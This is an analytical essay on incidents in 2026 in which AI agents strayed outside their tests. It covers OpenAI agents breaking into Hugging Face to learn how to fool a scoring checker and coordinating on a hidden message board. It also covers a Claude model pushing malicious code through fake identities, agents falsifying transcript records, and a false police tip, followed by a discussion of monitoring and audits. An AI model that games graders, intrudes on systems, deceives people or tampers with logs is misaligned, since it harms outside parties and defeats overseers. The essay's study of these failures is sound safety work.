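| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days for Hugging Face, about a week for OpenAI |
| Agents, mostly running a Claude model, targeted real people during a British government test | 25 to 28 July | The testers' security team | Up to three days |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to the police | July | Anthropic | About two months |
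| A Claude model got into an outside organisation's system without permission | January | Anthropic | About seven months |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards and believed the models had no internet access. The models got online anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

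Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, credits the detection to monitoring software that uses AI to separate real signs of an attack from routine noise. The company knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a separate attack. On 19 July a security tool raised an alarm about agents that were attacking OpenAI's own computers. While following this up, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they compared notes with Hugging Face and saw that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Without the attack on its own computers, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part, although Hugging Face had by then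 found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own evidence.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes three earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using a software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
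- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

In June the staff on call knew roughly what the agents were doing but did not act on it, so detection failed at the fourth step. In July they acted, but treated the problem as a software fault. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages. The agents set up a new message board the day after testing resumed.

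A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because in June OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it isolated its tests, monitored them and had staff on call. It would have been more useful to ask what the last three alarms were about and what the company did after each.

OpenAI also had a suitable monitoring tool, an automatic reviewer that it runs on some of its commercial products, but it was not using the tool on these tests. When the company later ran it on records of the attack, the tool flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company now plans to monitor its research systems more closely, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company still has not published the instructions it gave the agents.

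### What METR found in six days

OpenAI then invited METR in, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

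METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. They believed the software would check their answers and also whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the second check. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding each other.

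The correction matters for preventing cheating. Hiding the answers better would have done little, because the agents already had them. Checking that the tasks can be solved is more promising. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be hacked in the way the task requires, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Any checklist could include a question about whether somebody has confirmed that every task has a solution, but only an investigation showed that the question was important.

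METR did not detect the attack, and its agreement with OpenAI limited what it could investigate. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own computers. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how much damage the agents did, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or the quality of the company's own inquiry and planned fixes. METR attributes much of what it reports about the models and the data to OpenAI.

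OpenAI first supplied the investigators with about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a selection tends to miss agents that used the board but did not take part in the attack. METR pointed out the gaps in two draft reports, and OpenAI responded by sharing a much broader set. The extra access mattered because, until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken the name of one of the leading agents for a phase of a project.

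Many transcripts ran to millions of words or fragments of words, so nobody could have read them all in six days. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the computing free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious. METR noticed no deliberate lies, but doubts that it would have caught them.

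The records were not wholly reliable either, because an agent had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but a successful forgery might leave no trace. Forms filled in by a company don't usually carry this risk of the system tampering with the evidence, although the company may slant its answers.

Safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered both Hugging Face and METR. They blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines. METR met a similar obstacle until OpenAI removed the safeguards for it. An outside investigator without OpenAI's goodwill would have faced the same restrictions as Hugging Face and would not have had Hugging Face's logs.

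### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often before their release. In late July it was running a hacking exercise with seven models. It had left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, to test the models at their most capable.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems in an unusual way. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counts 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found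 no evidence of harm.

The one-hour response was fast, but the activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm, and AISI had nothing in place to monitor the exercise as it ran. AISI also concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, although the agent also broke the rules in other runs where the instructions were correct.

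AISI neither built nor deployed the model, so this was fully an outside test, and it revealed conduct that AISI says it had never seen so clearly. But the test also caused the danger, and the last safeguard ended up being a volunteer unconnected with it.

As with Waymo's school bus fault, a short test could easily have missed the worst of this conduct. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, but the attack on the software project came mainly from one run. If the true rate is one in 43 and the runs are independent, a tester who did ten runs would have seen such an attack with a probability of

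1 − (42/43)¹⁰ ≈ 21%.

It would take about 127 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A rate based on a single case is very uncertain. The runs were also not fully independent, because some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

On the same day in October, AISI and Anthropic published separate inquiries into the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) examined whether alignment failures, meaning failures of the model to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed. Its researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm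 real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

So "it thought it was only a test" is a weak excuse, at least in this case. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat a model's bad behavior as important evidence even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

Having two inquiries was useful because they disagreed on some points. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. If only the developer had investigated, readers might never have learned that test awareness was a serious explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts the basic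 facts, including the count of 9 out of 43 runs.

### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic had been reviewing its own records since the summer. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the search had left out a set in which the model also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January. Having to prepare records for an outsider exposed the gap in Anthropic's own search before METR had read anything.

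Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed 77 working years to review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is only partly reassuring. If the search catches each serious incident independently with probability *r*, the chance that it finds all four known ones is *r*⁴, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.47. Finding all four is therefore compatible with a search that misses half of serious incidents. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and an earlier search had already found three of them, so they may have been easier to find than other kinds of incidents.

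On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases of four kinds, including working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the impact minimal.

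The sensitive form appears to be the one described in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty. The message dated from July, and the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

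Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it. The police had received an anonymous tip that looked like nonsense and had marked it as spam. Only Anthropic's records could connect it to an AI model. Outsiders depend on the company to search its files for harms like this and publish what it finds. Anthropic did both without waiting for a scandal, but it also decided what counted as minimal and withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request.

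### Auditing the company as well as the product

In these cases outsiders came in after something had gone wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose making outside audits routine. In what they call "frontier AI auditing", independent experts would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see information that the public can't, such as the inner workings of a model and records of how the company trained it and how managers made decisions.

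Most outside assessments today use only public information and products that anyone can try. When developers share more, they usually do so under private contracts and can strongly influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what gets published. METR's agreement with OpenAI was unusual mainly because METR could describe its terms.

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as facilitating self-harm. They would examine the whole organisation, because a system can cause harm even if no customer uses it. Brundage and colleagues made this argument six months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which supports it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, so an audit of OpenAI's products would have missed most of them. An auditor of the whole company might have asked in early July why on-call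 staff had let the test continue.

Audits differ greatly in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1:** The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the best that anyone does at present, and the proposed minimum for all leading developers.
- **AAL-2:** The auditors get more non-public information, take less of what the company tells them on trust, and assess risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
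- **AAL-3:** The auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures. Nobody can yet do this.
- **AAL-4:** The auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet do this either.

A clean report at the first level therefore means that the auditors found no problem, assuming the company told them the truth. This is better than a form completed by the developer, because outsiders asked the questions and looked at some of the evidence. But an audit at this level would not expose a company determined to hide something.

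METR's inquiry seems closer to the scheme's first level than to the second, though it doesn't fit either exactly. METR had raw transcripts and interviews, which is more than most outsiders get, but it examined one incident and accepted many of OpenAI's statements.

How long an audit's findings stay valid matters as well as how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. Each finding would come with a list of its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer held. OpenAI's test environment changed several times between May and July, so an annual certificate would have been of little use.

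### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and make people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without involving the company, but have not settled on one.

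METR avoids the problem by accepting no payment other than free computing, but it still needs companies to give it access. It writes that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in the drafting and the negotiations over what to remove. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stands by its conclusions and states that it mentioned every important removal.

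There is no reason to doubt that, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. But the pressure comes from needing permission, so abolishing fees would not remove it. The federal investigators who examined Uber's crash in Tempe did not face it, because a company involved in an accident doesn't decide whether they come or which days they may look at. An AI investigator with similar legal powers could be blunter. However, it would probably get less of the willing help from staff that METR found valuable, and a government would have to find people with the right skills.

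In September 2026 California enacted bills on organisations that verify AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. Unless the bills provide otherwise, they are not yet in force, because Californian laws signed in September normally take effect in January at the earliest. A register would let the public see who the auditors are, but New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that this won't be enough. Auditors there were formally independent but worked from whatever data the companies gave them.

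Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient. At present, their incentives mainly discourage strictness.

### Can a test predict what a model will do?

Testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so the results may be a poor guide to the version that customers use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems in the hacking test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it added ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The July attack is therefore not a reliable forecast of what ChatGPT will do to its users.

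The agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during the test, so the result also shouldn't be dismissed as artificial. Developers run their most capable models internally, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Auditors need to examine both internal and public use and report on them separately.

Models are harder to evaluate when they recognise that they are being tested. AISI reports that two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its tests. But it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

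An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test runs, the testers will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%,

while the rate in real use, where it suspects nothing, is 10%. Now suppose that a new version suspects a test 99% of the time and is otherwise identical. The measured rate falls to about 1.1%. The new model looks much safer, and nothing has changed for the people who use it. This is why the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about the newer Claude models matters so much.

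Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and attacked them anyway, and believing that nobody real was involved may have worsened its conduct. Testers can't simply adjust their results up or down without knowing which effect is stronger.

Records of real work are a partial solution because they show what a model did in situations that nobody designed as a test. Anthropic's October report drew on internal use as well as evaluations. But another AI model now usually searches the records, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that give invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder.

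### When an audit protects the company

An audit certificate can give false assurance just as a completed form can, and it carries more authority. A company could also use it as a legal defence, arguing that it had taken reasonable care because an auditor had approved its test environment, even though its own staff had seen agents breaking the rules. If a certificate automatically brought legal protection, companies would have a strong incentive to choose the least demanding auditor.

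A court can reasonably treat an audit as evidence of care without letting it settle whether the developer is liable. It can ask what the audit covered, at which assurance level, and whether its assumptions still held. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, but they add that this protection must not leave a gap in liability.

Even a good audit may change nothing. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by regulators, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability they were meant to produce. The inquiries of 2026 had more effect than most, at least on the organisations under scrutiny. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its hacking exercises and is adding live monitoring. Anthropic restricted some types of internet access during testing, and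 its disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to a deeper investigation of their causes, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. Such investigations are still voluntary, and the company can exclude the most awkward questions. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). METR's report will be of limited help to the court on that point because its agreed scope excluded the adequacy of the safeguards, among other subjects.
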